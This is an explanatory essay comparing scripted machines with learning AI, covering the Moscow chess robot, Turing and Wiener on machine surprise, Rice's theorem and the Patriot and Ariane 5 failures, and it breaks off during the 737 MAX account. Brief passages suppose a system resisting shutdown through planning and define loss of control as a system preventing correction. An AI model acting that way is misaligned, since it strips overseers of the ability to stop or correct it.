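# Whether scripted, non-learning machines are as dangerous as AI systems that learn

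## What a scripted machine is and which risks are being compared

A scripted machine follows rules that people wrote and that experience does not alter. Lifts, washing machines and most factory robots are scripted. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error, and nobody writes its rules one by one. Public worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is mainly about learned systems, and often about the possibility that one might become self-aware. Yet machines that neither learn nor are self-aware have injured and killed people for decades, which raises the question of how far the dangers usually attributed to advanced AI depend on learning.

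### The Moscow chess robot

At the Moscow Chess Open on 19 July 2022, a robot arm closed on a seven-year-old opponent's finger and held it for several seconds until four adults freed him, according to The Irish Times' *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent* (2022). Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said the robot had broken the finger and the boy played on the next day in a plaster cast. ChessTech's *Robot squeezes finger* (2022) called the reports of a fracture false but gave no source, so Lazarev's version is better supported.

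To capture a piece, a chess robot's arm first lifts the opponent's piece off the square and then sets its own piece down there. According to McGourty's *Chess robot breaks boy's finger*, the accident happened after the robot had cleared the square d1, when the boy recaptured there before the arm had put its own piece down. His hand was on the square where the program still had a movement to complete.

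Most of what is public about the robot's control dates from 2010, when an earlier version, designed by Konstantin Kosteniuk, played the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. New Atlas' *'Chess Terminator' robot takes on former champ Kramnik in blitz match* explained that the pieces carried sensors that let the machine register moves, and that it had no optical device of any kind. It therefore had no means of detecting a hand. The 2022 machine may have differed, since New Atlas described a three-pronged hand, while Assembly's *How to Conduct a Robot Risk Assessment* describes a six-axis arm with a two-finger gripper, programmed to play three opponents at once. A reader's comment under Chess in Translation's *Kramnik and the robot* (2010) reports at second hand that the software choosing the moves was Rybka, a chess program that searches many possible continuations and picks the one with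 the best score.

These gaps matter less than they might seem to. Even if the owner had replaced Rybka by 2022 with a program trained on millions of games, that program would only have decided which piece went to d1. The routine that moved the piece there would still have caught the boy's finger.

It was unclear whether the robot's makers had explained the accident, according to BusinessGhana's *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old’s finger during tournament in Russia*. The statements in the press come from chess officials, who had reasons to protect the event. Lazarev said that the federation had only rented the robot and that its operators would have to think about stronger protection. Sergey Smagin, a federation vice-president, said that the boy had apparently violated safety rules, and called the robot "absolutely safe". The grandmaster Sergey Karjakin guessed at a software error, but the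 accident could have happened without one, since an arm that completes its capture without checking for a hand may be doing exactly what it was programmed to do. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, gave a similar explanation in Dazed's *Why did a chess-playing robot break a child’s finger*, saying that the child replied faster than the program allowed for. He blamed the people who built the robot and the people who switched it on.

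Neither learning nor awareness plays any part in that chain of events. The Irish Times described the robot as "apparently unsettled" by the boy's quick replies. Robophilosophy's *Chess Robot Breaks Finger of Young Opponent at the Moscow Open* objected that the robot was not unsettled and simply fell short of current safety regulations. That judgment is based on a general comparison with modern industrial arms, not on an inspection of this one, but it fits the remedies that BusinessGhana lists, which are ordinary engineering: a camera above the board that stops the arm when a foreign object appears, or a limit on the force of the grip.

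### Automation and autonomy

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. A sensor turns something in the surroundings, such as the position of a chess piece, into a signal the program can use. An actuator, such as a motor, valve or brake, turns the program's signals into a physical effect. Automation means giving a machine a task that people would otherwise do.

Autonomy is harder to define, and engineers disagree about whether it includes learning. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) calls a system autonomous if it can operate independently of human control. The paper describes a cycle of four steps: the system senses its surroundings, builds a more abstract picture of them (an air-pressure reading becomes an altitude), decides what to do, and acts, which changes the surroundings and starts the cycle again. Conventional components, trained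 ones or a mixture can carry out the two middle steps. One of the paper's examples is the Docklands Light Railway in London, which has run for years with a good safety record, helped by barriers that keep people off the tracks and signalling that controls the traffic.

*Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2021) sets a stricter test for autonomy, with five functions. The first four are perception, updating an internal picture of the world, choosing goals and planning, which together resemble the four-step cycle. The fifth is self-adaptation, which means the system must adjust its own goals and planning over time through learning and reasoning. A railway that applies the same rules every day would fail this test. The looser definition works better for comparing risks, because requiring learning would exclude every scripted machine and so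 settle part of the question before anyone looked at an accident.

McDermid and colleagues also rank the difficulties. In their view, the most fundamental for safety is that machines make decisions without the understanding of context that people bring to a task. They call machine learning a "secondary, but very important" challenge. The ranking is based on their judgement as safety engineers rather than a count of accidents, but they attribute much of the problem to handing decisions to a machine, which people can do whether the machine is scripted or learned.

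### Written or trained, fixed or changing

The phrase "a machine that learns" can mean that the machine got its rules by learning, or that its rules change once it is in use.

A little notation keeps them apart. At time *t* a machine receives an input *x*ₜ, holds a short-term record *s*ₜ (for the chess robot, the position on the board) and produces an action *a*ₜ:

*a*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *s*ₜ; *θ*)

The symbol *θ* stands for whatever determines how the machine responds to its inputs. In a scripted machine, *θ* is the written rules and their settings. In a neural network, a program made up of many simple connected units, *θ* is the parameters, the numbers that training has adjusted. The first question is where *θ* came from. Harel and colleagues draw this distinction between approaches in which a designer prescribes the processing step by step and "data-driven" ones, in which the behaviour derives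 from observation. The second question is whether *θ* stays the same in use or an updating rule keeps replacing it in light of what has happened. Either answer to the first question can go with either answer to the second, so there are four combinations.

| | Rules stay fixed in use | Rules change in use |
|---|---|---|
| **People wrote the rules** | A welding robot that repeats a programmed path | A hand-written controller that retunes its own settings as a motor wears |
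| **Training produced the rules** | A frozen neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images | A recommendation system that updates itself after every click |

Only the welding robot is a fully scripted machine. The self-tuning controller is slightly less so. Engineers wrote both its control rule and the rule for adjusting it, and they can limit how far the settings move, but by the end of the year the machine responds a little differently than it did at the beginning. The recommendation system uses online learning, which means it continues to learn while in use.

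The pedestrian detector causes the most confusion. It is a frozen model, meaning its parameters no longer change, so it is a fixed program like the welding robot's. The language model behind a chatbot is also frozen for as long as its maker leaves the parameters alone between releases. The phrase "non-learning in use" therefore fails to separate traditional machinery from modern AI. The fear that AI will rewrite itself while running doesn't apply to frozen models, and anyone who considers a machine harmless because it has stopped learning would have to call many of today's AI systems harmless. A frozen model differs from the welding robot's program because no person wrote its rules, so no one can simply read them to find out what it will do.

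A machine can update its memory without changing its rules. The chess robot updates its record of the position after every move, which changes *s* but not *θ*. The boundary between the two is mathematically arbitrary, because *θ* can be counted as part of the record, which makes even an online learner a fixed program with an unusually large memory. The distinction still matters in practice because testers examine a machine with a particular *θ*. If *θ* changes afterwards, their results are for a version of the machine that is no longer in service.

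Real machines also combine scripted and learned components. A car may use a trained network to detect pedestrians and a few lines of hand-written code to apply the brakes, and an accident can start in either component or in the way they interact. Much of the comparison is therefore between components, and a whole vehicle or weapon may carry the risks of both.

### Why self-awareness drops out

Engineers use the word "self-awareness" in a narrow sense. Harel and colleagues report that it implies an ability to perceive changes in the environment and to use knowledge of one's own states to react to them. A lift programmed to weigh its load and stay still when the load is too heavy has a modest version of this. The popular sense, an inner experience of being oneself, does not help explain how an injury happens, because a gripper exerts the same force on a finger whether or not the machine experiences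 anything. If anything, the Moscow robot hurt the boy because it detected too little.

Harm depends on what a machine does and on what it can reach or switch on. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) is about learned systems, but several of the risk factors it lists concern how a system is used rather than how it works inside. A slightly inaccurate essay-scoring program does little damage when it comments on ungraded homework and a great deal when it marks a national examination. A cleaning robot faces weather, rough ground and a far wider range of events in a park than in a flat. The most damage a fault can do is lower in a system that serves 42 people than in one used worldwide. These differences in risk would remain if scripted programs replaced the learned ones.

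Tan and colleagues hold that software has always harmed people outside the organisations that made it, and that the spread of machine learning has made such harm more likely and more severe, and has added new risks from learned behaviour. They state this as the premise of their framework and do not measure it.

A machine doesn't need a self to resist being switched off, though it seems as if it would. It only needs a program that can work out that a shutdown would keep it from its objective and find a way to avoid it, which takes search and planning.

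### Four kinds of risk, four measures

Published lists of AI risks run long. The scheme behind the AI Incident Database's *Incident 241*, the Moscow robot's entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has seven domains, among them discrimination, misinformation and privacy. It files the broken finger under "lack of capability or robustness" and marks it as unintentional. For setting scripted machines beside learned ones, a shorter division by the route to harm is enough:

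- An accident is harm that nobody intended, from one machine and the people around it. The broken finger is an example.
- Harm from interacting systems arises when several machines, each of them working as its makers meant, respond to one another and produce a result that none of the makers planned.
- Deliberate misuse is the use or alteration of a machine on purpose to cause harm.
- Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. In the strong sense of the term, they cannot because the system itself acts to prevent it.

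The danger of two machines can be compared on at least four measures, and the result may differ from one measure to another. Two of these are the consequence of an event and its likelihood, which are combined in the definition of risk that Tan and colleagues take from the International Organization for Standardization.

A count of harms means little without a count of the occasions on which harm could have occurred. Smagin said that the accident was the robot's first in 15 years of play, as The Moscow Times reported in *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger* (2022), but nobody has said how many games that covers or how many of the opponents were small children playing hurriedly. The Irish Times likewise repeats a 2015 study's figure of one death a year from industrial robots in the United States, without the number of robots or the hours that people spend near them. Scripted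 machines are so common that they could cause more injuries in total than systems that learn and still be safer per hour of use.

Severity should be assessed separately from likelihood because multiplying the two can hide what people care about. A machine that injures one person every year and one that injures a hundred people once a century cause the same average number of injuries per year, but few regulators would treat them alike. Much of the concern about advanced AI is about the second kind of machine.

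Correctability means that people can stop a harm that is under way and remove its cause afterwards. Harel and colleagues ask designers to give special attention to the controls people use to interrupt an autonomous system. In Moscow, stopping the harm went badly because the adults had to struggle with the gripper by hand. Removing the cause looks easy, because the camera or the force limit would be simple to add.

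The last measure is how well people foresaw the harm, or could have. McGourty recalls that during the 2010 game, Kramnik held out his hand to offer a draw while the robot was paused, and had to pull it back very fast when the arm resumed play. One commenter under the New Atlas article disputed its account of the episode. If McGourty's account is roughly right, the robot's operators had seen a hand in the arm's path twelve years before the arm caught one.

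## Whether a machine that only follows instructions can surprise its makers

People who trust scripted machines more than learned ones often reason in three steps:

1. People wrote every rule in the machine.
2. The machine does nothing except follow those rules.
3. So the people who wrote the rules know what the machine will do.

If the third step held, makers could find every dangerous behaviour before selling the machine. The first two steps are true of any scripted machine in working order. The third does not follow from them, because they describe where the behaviour comes from, not what anyone knows about it. The dispute about the third step began with a remark from 1843.

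### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In 1843, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. To discourage exaggerated hopes, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

In the same notes, Lovelace pointed out that nobody needs to have solved a problem before giving it to the engine, so long as they know which operations to order. One of her examples was the motion of the Moon, for which astronomers had calculated some 295 terms and agreed exactly on only 101. An engine that settled such disagreements would be useful because its makers did not already know the answers.

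In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) treated Ada Lovelace's remark as an objection to the idea that machines could think. He thought a better version of the objection was that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and he replied that machines often surprised him. He would hurriedly assume, for example, that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit, forget that he had only assumed it, and then be surprised when he was wrong. He expected critics to answer that such surprises were his own doing and reflected no credit on the machine. Even if they were right, an injury caused by such a surprise would be just as serious.

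Turing thought people believe machines cannot surprise us because they assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at the same moment. He called this a fallacy and thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to it. A beginner can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, and those rules determine whether White can force a win, but even grandmasters don't know whether White can. The third step of the reassuring argument depends on the same assumption.

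Turing also remarked in a footnote that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only", though people often quote her as if she had said that a machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to do. Her sentence describes something the engine is able to do, and adding "only" turns it into a limit on everything the engine might do. Turing found that version strange, since most of the programs people could put into a machine would make it do something they could not make sense of. Someone who writes a faulty program, for example, orders the machine to do something without knowing it.

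Elsewhere in the paper, Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies alone to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. Someone with the program's text could have worked out any reply by hand, slowly, so the challenge matters most to a buyer, inspector or accident investigator who has to judge a machine from the outside.

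Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Turing answered a claim Lovelace had not made. Lovelace wrote about originating things and never mentioned surprise, and either can occur without the other. A rainbow can surprise someone without originating anything, and a friend's original theorem may not be surprising. Delacroix separates trivial surprises, which come from people's limited ability to store and process information, from those that make people rethink how they understand something. She considers Turing's surprise about voltages trivial. On her account, even AlphaGo, a Go program that learned, originated nothing when its "move 37" upset assumptions that experts had shared. The rules of Go already allowed the move, and human experts were needed to see why it mattered. She concludes that Lovelace is still right about originality.

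This is a good objection to Turing's argument about thinking, but trivial surprises are enough for the argument about danger. When the Moscow chess robot closed its gripper on a boy's finger, it did nothing original, but the people around it had failed to anticipate what it would do. A machine can surprise people without being original, so its lack of originality is no evidence that it will behave as they expect.

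### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

The dispute turned to danger in 1960, when *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960) began by attacking the reassuring argument. He complained that people believed nothing could come out of a machine that had not been put into it, and that they concluded humans would always be able to interfere with the machine.

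Wiener conceded that people might eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they could build. But that understanding might come long after the machine had finished its task, too late for criticism to prevent any harm. To ward off a disaster, people's understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance.

The article's subtitle is about machines that learn, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* presents Wiener as a forerunner of today's warnings about AI. Only some of his claims depend on learning, however. His main example was a program for playing checkers (draughts) that studied the record of past games and changed the weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces lost. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat their programmers and so escaped "completely effective control". By comparison, a program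 with fixed weights seems rigid to its opponent, because a trick that beats it once is likely to work again, whereas a learning program may have adjusted to it.

Wiener's argument from speed applies even to machines that don't learn. A driver may see a wall too late to stop, and a person may likewise find out what a fast machine is doing too late to use a working off switch. He compared people in that position to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot feel the position of their bodies. His warning about machines that pursue a badly stated purpose, such as a bottle factory that keeps producing until its owner is bankrupt, also applies to machines that don't learn. Wiener tied the problem of speed to "the learning machine", but he added that similar problems arise whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales. He also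 thought that non-learning automata were probably already in use for "push-button war".

People can study a scripted machine's fixed rules at leisure before switching it on, an advantage over learning machines that Wiener did not discuss. How much this helps depends on how much of the machine's future behaviour such study can cover.

Arthur Samuel, who had written a learning checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. As quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will and does not work by magic, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.

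Samuel was right about where a machine's behaviour comes from. But "put in" can mean only the rules a programmer wrote, or those rules and everything that follows from them. Programmers know their rules but have worked out only some of what follows. For example, the machine may derive Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" before any person does. If Wiener was right that checkers programs beat the people who wrote them, those people evidently did not know every move their programs would make. Both claims can be true of the same machine, because Samuel's was about the source of its behaviour and Wiener's was about when people come to understand it.

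Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981, when he called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* because computers had greatly helped human progress. That judgement is about the overall effect of computers, and it could be true even if they had often surprised their makers. Samuel also quoted a milder passage from a 1952 paper, in which Wiener said that the danger of machines did not come from any will of their own but only from their being "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which a scripted machine can embody as well as any other.

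### Langton's ant

A deterministic machine gives the same output whenever its starting state and its inputs are the same. It is predictable only if people know that state and those inputs and can work out what the machine will do before it acts, with enough time to respond. Determinism does not separate scripted machines from learned ones, because a frozen model whose program includes no random choices is deterministic too.

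Langton's ant, a model that several researchers invented independently in the 1980s, shows how hard the working out can be when everything else is known. An imaginary ant stands on an endless grid of black and white squares. *Langton's Ant from the Ant's referential* (2017) gives its two rules:

- On a white square, the ant turns 90° to the right, changes the square to black and moves forward one square.
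- On a black square, the ant turns 90° to the left, changes the square to white and moves forward one square.

Suppose every square is white and the ant faces north. It turns east, blackens its square and steps forward. It does the same on the next three squares, turning south, then west, then north, and after four steps it is back where it started. That square is now black, so on the fifth step the ant turns left instead, makes the square white again and steps west. A reader can work out the later steps by hand on squared paper.

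For the first few hundred steps, the ant makes simple, often symmetrical patterns. The pattern then becomes irregular, and the ant appears to wander at random until about step 10,000. After that, with no change in the rules, it starts to repeat a sequence of 104 steps. Each repetition moves it two squares diagonally, so it builds an endless track that researchers call the highway.

Nothing in the two rules suggests the number 104. According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), a mathematician who had never seen the ant could not say where it would end up without simulating each step. Small changes to the starting pattern also affect how long the irregular phase lasts. Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao report in *Ants on the highway* (2024) that when a single black square lies within three squares of the ant, this phase mostly lasts from 1,000 to 100,000 steps.

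Researchers have tried many starting patterns with a finite number of black squares, and in every simulation the ant has eventually built the same highway. No one has proved that it must. *Sideways on the highways* (Lutfalla, 2025) gives a reason to be careful about such a record. It describes two ants that use more colours, both found during a mass exploration by computer. One of them uses six colours. From one finite starting pattern, it moves off horizontally and repeats itself every 300 steps. From another, it walks around a rectangle that grows forever. Lutfalla proved the horizontal track by running the ant until the same local pattern reappeared further along. Similarly, a thousand runs of a machine that end the same way are good evidence about the next run, but they don't prove that every starting point leads to the same result.

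The ant is a toy example. Engineers who build lifts choose rules whose consequences they can follow, and most scripted machines are far easier to predict than the ant. The ant shows only that the consequences of rules can be unclear even when the rules are few, fixed, free of chance and open for anyone to read. Running a copy of the ant is also an easy way to predict it, since a computer gets through 10,000 steps almost instantly. This works because nothing outside the grid affects the ant. A simulation of the chess robot would have had to include where the boy was going to put his hand.

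### Counting the cases

If nobody knows which inputs a machine will receive, its makers could try to test them all, but the number of combinations makes this difficult. A machine that responds to one on/off condition, such as whether a door is open, has two combinations to test. Each additional independent condition doubles the number, so *n* conditions give 2ⁿ combinations.

| Independent on/off conditions | Combinations | Time to test them all at a million a second |
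|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1.05 million | about 1 second |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 18 minutes |
| 40 | about 1.10 × 10¹² | about 13 days |
| 50 | about 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | about 36 years |
| 60 | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | about 36,500 years |

Sixty conditions are not many. A machine with only six on/off sensors reaches sixty in ten readings, which can form 2⁶⁰ different sequences. At ten readings a second, each sequence takes one second. Order and timing often decide whether there is an accident, as they did in Moscow.

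The calculation assumes that the conditions are independent. In real machines they often are not, which reduces the number of possible combinations by an amount that varies. A chessboard has 64 squares, each occupied or empty, and never holds more than 32 pieces, but that limit removes less than half of the 2⁶⁴ patterns. The makers can save more testing if the program handles conditions separately. If sixty conditions fall into ten groups of six and no group affects how the program treats another, the makers need to test only 64 combinations in each group, or 640 in all. Good engineers divide programs this way for that reason. They then have to establish that the groups are separate, because an overlooked connection between two of them leaves cases that no one has tested.

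Learned systems are no easier to test exhaustively. Even a small black-and-white camera image has far more than sixty on/off points, and a trained network may combine any of them. But the makers of a scripted machine cannot claim to know what it will do just because they tested it, unless the machine is very simple or they can show that the untested cases resemble the tested ones.

### Rice's theorem

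The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is safe. With such a tool, people could examine a program instead of testing it, and the third step of the reassuring argument would hold.

Rice's theorem applies to every property of what a program does, rather than how its text looks, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no single procedure can correctly determine, in finite time for every possible program, whether the program has it.

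The proof builds on a result that Turing published in 1936. Suppose there were a program *H* that could always tell whether a given program, run on a given input, would eventually stop. Someone could then write a program *D* that takes the text of any program and uses *H* to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. *D* then runs for ever if the program would stop, and stops if it would not. When *D* is given its own text, it must run for ever if it stops, and stop if it runs for ever. Both cases are contradictions, so *H* cannot exist.

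Next, suppose there were a checker that could always tell whether a program would ever order a gripper to close. Take any program *M* and any input *x*, and write a new program *T* with two instructions:

1. Run *M* on *x* as a pure calculation, with no connection to the gripper.
2. Order the gripper to close.

*T* reaches its second instruction only if *M* stops, so the checker's answer about *T* would reveal whether *M* stops on *x*. The checker could then be used to build *H*, which is impossible. The general proof, for a property *P*, has the same form. It assumes that a program which runs for ever and produces nothing lacks *P* (if such a program has *P*, the proof uses the opposite property instead). *T* now runs *M* on *x* and then behaves exactly like *G*, a program that has *P*. *T* therefore has *P* if *M* stops and lacks it otherwise, so a checker for *P* could also be used to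 build *H*.

Langton's ant follows very simple rules, yet *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, by Gajardo, Moreira and Goles, shows how to arrange black and white squares so that the ant's path computes any logical circuit. With an infinite starting pattern, the ant can imitate a general-purpose computer, and no general method can then answer some questions about what it will do. The proof does not extend this result to finite patterns. If the ant always reaches the highway from a finite pattern, anyone could answer such questions by running it until the highway appears.

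Rice ruled out a procedure that works for every program, but a manufacturer needs to check only the program in its own machine, and it can write that program to be easy to check. For example, if a gripper routine has no loops and its only order to close comes directly after a test of a hand sensor, anyone who reads it can see that the program never gives the order when that test has just detected a hand. The text does not show whether the sensor works, or whether a hand will arrive a moment later. Checking tools can also avoid Rice's result by sometimes answering "don't know", as long as the manufacturer rejects any program that gets that answer.

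The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A deterministic machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so without new input it must, within 2ⁿ steps, either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. In principle, people could settle any question about it by running it for long enough. But a single kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, so about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. Limited memory helps only with tiny machines, unless people find an argument that covers enormous numbers of states at once, as they have in proofs about some real programs.

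Makers of scripted machines can therefore know a great deal about what their machines will do, but writing the rules is not enough. They also have to design the machines to be predictable and analyze how they will behave.

### Predicting the machine, its actions and its effects

People also mean different things when they call a machine predictable. In *Mystery Machines* (2020), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) complained of "significant ambiguity" on this point in debates about autonomous weapons. The study it announced, Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), starts from the ordinary idea that an AI system should do what people expect, and distinguishes between the predictability of the system itself, of its operation and of its effects.

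The Moscow chess robot shows how much the predictability of a system, its operation and its effects can differ. The system may have been very predictable, since the arm would probably have made the same movements each time if someone had ordered it to capture on d1 a hundred times. Its operation was harder to predict because nobody could list before the game which squares the arm would visit, and when. Its effects also depended on where a seven-year-old put his hand. The reassuring argument that a scripted machine cannot surprise its makers is most convincing for the system and less so for the effects, which are what injure people.

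A machine's effects can also be easier to predict than its operation. Nobody can predict which ball a lottery machine will release next, but everyone can predict that the spectators will be safe, because the balls are light and stay inside the drum. Similarly, designers can make a robot's effects easier to predict by limiting the force of its grip, even though the arm's next movement remains just as hard to predict.

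When UNIDIR published Holland Michel's next study, it reported that he had gone further and said that autonomous weapons are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This is too strong a claim about every machine that acts without human control, since the makers of a simple lift can list most of the ways it might fail. The claim fits better when a machine has many possible inputs and works in surroundings that its makers do not control, which can also be true of a scripted machine.

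*Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, treats predictability as a matter of degree, which people could in theory express as a probability. On this account, a weapon is predictable to the degree that it will behave as people anticipate "within the task limits for which the system is designed". Engineers who measure that probability inside those limits learn little about what the same fixed rules will do outside them.

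## How fixed rules fail when conditions differ from those assumed

A machine's operating conditions are the surroundings, inputs, duration and uses for which its makers designed and tested it. Every rule in a scripted machine depends on some of these conditions. For example, a program that raises the barrier at a level crossing whenever the track sensor sends no signal depends on the sensor working and on trains staying below a certain speed. The engineers may have written such assumptions down or thought them too obvious to mention.

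A scripted machine computes its action from its current input and its short-term record. Engineers check that the action is safe as long as some assumption about the world is true, but the assumption itself is usually not part of the machine's calculation. If the input and record are the same whether or not the assumption is true, a deterministic machine must take the same action in both cases, even if the action is safe in one and deadly in the other. For example, a railway crossing may raise its barrier when the track sensor is silent, on the assumption that silence means there is no train. If someone has cut the sensor's wire, the barrier goes up even when a train is coming.

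Railway engineers dealt with this problem by running a current through the rails. A train short-circuits the current and a broken wire interrupts it, so the signals respond to a broken wire as if it were a train. Designers can also add a second sensor and a rule that compares the two. Such measures let a machine distinguish situations that used to produce the same input, but only those that someone thought of. The comparison also assumes that the two sensors won't fail in the same way at the same time.

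### A clock that ran for 100 hours

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery guarding the nearby air base never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programmes for the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

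The Patriot's designers built it for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected a battery to run for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army left its batteries in fixed positions to defend against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

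When a Patriot's radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the system uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. It then processes only the radar signals from that area, called the range gate. If the object is there, the system confirms it as a Scud, but if the gate is in the wrong place, the system loses the missile.

The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends, just as 1/3 never ends in decimal notation. The computer cut it off to fit a 24-bit register, which left the stored value too small by about 0.000000095. University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* gives the calculation for 100 hours:

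100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO puts the error at 0.3433 seconds and the resulting shift of the range gate at 687 metres, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres. Either shift is large enough to put the target outside the gate. By GAO's figures, that happens once the shift reaches 137 metres, after about 20 hours.

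The small error in 0.1 does not explain the failure by itself. Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so nearly all of the error cancels if both times are too short by the same proportion. For two pulses a second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres. But programmers had changed the software during the conflict to cope with fast missiles, partly by adding a more accurate way of converting the clock's count to seconds. The program needed this conversion in about half a dozen places, and the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the whole 0.34-second error remained.

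Israeli commanders had connected data recorders to their Patriots, which US commanders had refused to do for fear of causing a shutdown. On 11 February, the Army learned from the Israeli data that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50% after about 20 hours, and the system could then no longer track a Scud. Army officials did not work this out because they assumed that nobody ran the system for so long. They corrected the software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the attack.

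Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct clock might not have saved the soldiers at Dhahran. The battery there failed by not firing, whereas in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

### Old code in a new rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Nobody was aboard, but the rocket and its cargo were worth $500 million, according to the University of Toronto. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the heads of the European Space Agency and the French space agency immediately set up an independent inquiry.

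The fault was in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's movements and orientation and sends them to the main computer, which steers. Its software was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4, where it worked well. Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) established the following sequence:

1. A routine that aligned the unit's instruments before launch kept running after lift-off, when it no longer served any purpose.
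2. The routine converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot be greater than 32,767. The value was too large and the conversion failed.
3. The specification required the unit to respond to any such error by reporting a failure, saving the details and shutting down its processor. The backup unit did this first, and the active unit did the same a fraction of a second later.
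4. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed it as flight data.
5. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air broke it apart.

The engineers had considered errors of this kind. They identified seven variables that might cause one, but protected only four to avoid overloading the computer. They left the other three unprotected because they thought those were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The velocity value did stay within the limit on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

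The routine kept running after lift-off because of another requirement from Ariane 4, where it let engineers restart a countdown after a last-minute hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

A backup unit protects well against random breakdowns. For example, if each of two units has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a flight, and the breakdowns are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. This calculation does not apply to a false assumption in software that both units share. Both units on the Ariane 501 flight ran the same program, so the conditions that stopped one were certain to stop the other. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the Ariane 5 programme had concentrated on random hardware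 failures and had treated software as correct until someone found a fault. The board recommended assuming that software is faulty until it has been shown to be correct.

The engineers could have exposed the problem on the ground by feeding the unit simulated signals for Ariane 5's planned trajectory. They first planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software stand-ins, partly because they considered the units already qualified.

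### One false reading on the 737 MAX

The sensors were working in the Patriot and Ariane failures, but false sensor readings contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than the previous model and mounted them higher and farther forward. This would have made the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allowed in some unusual manoeuvres, such as those near a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. Its input was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When that angle was high and the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to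 push the nose down.

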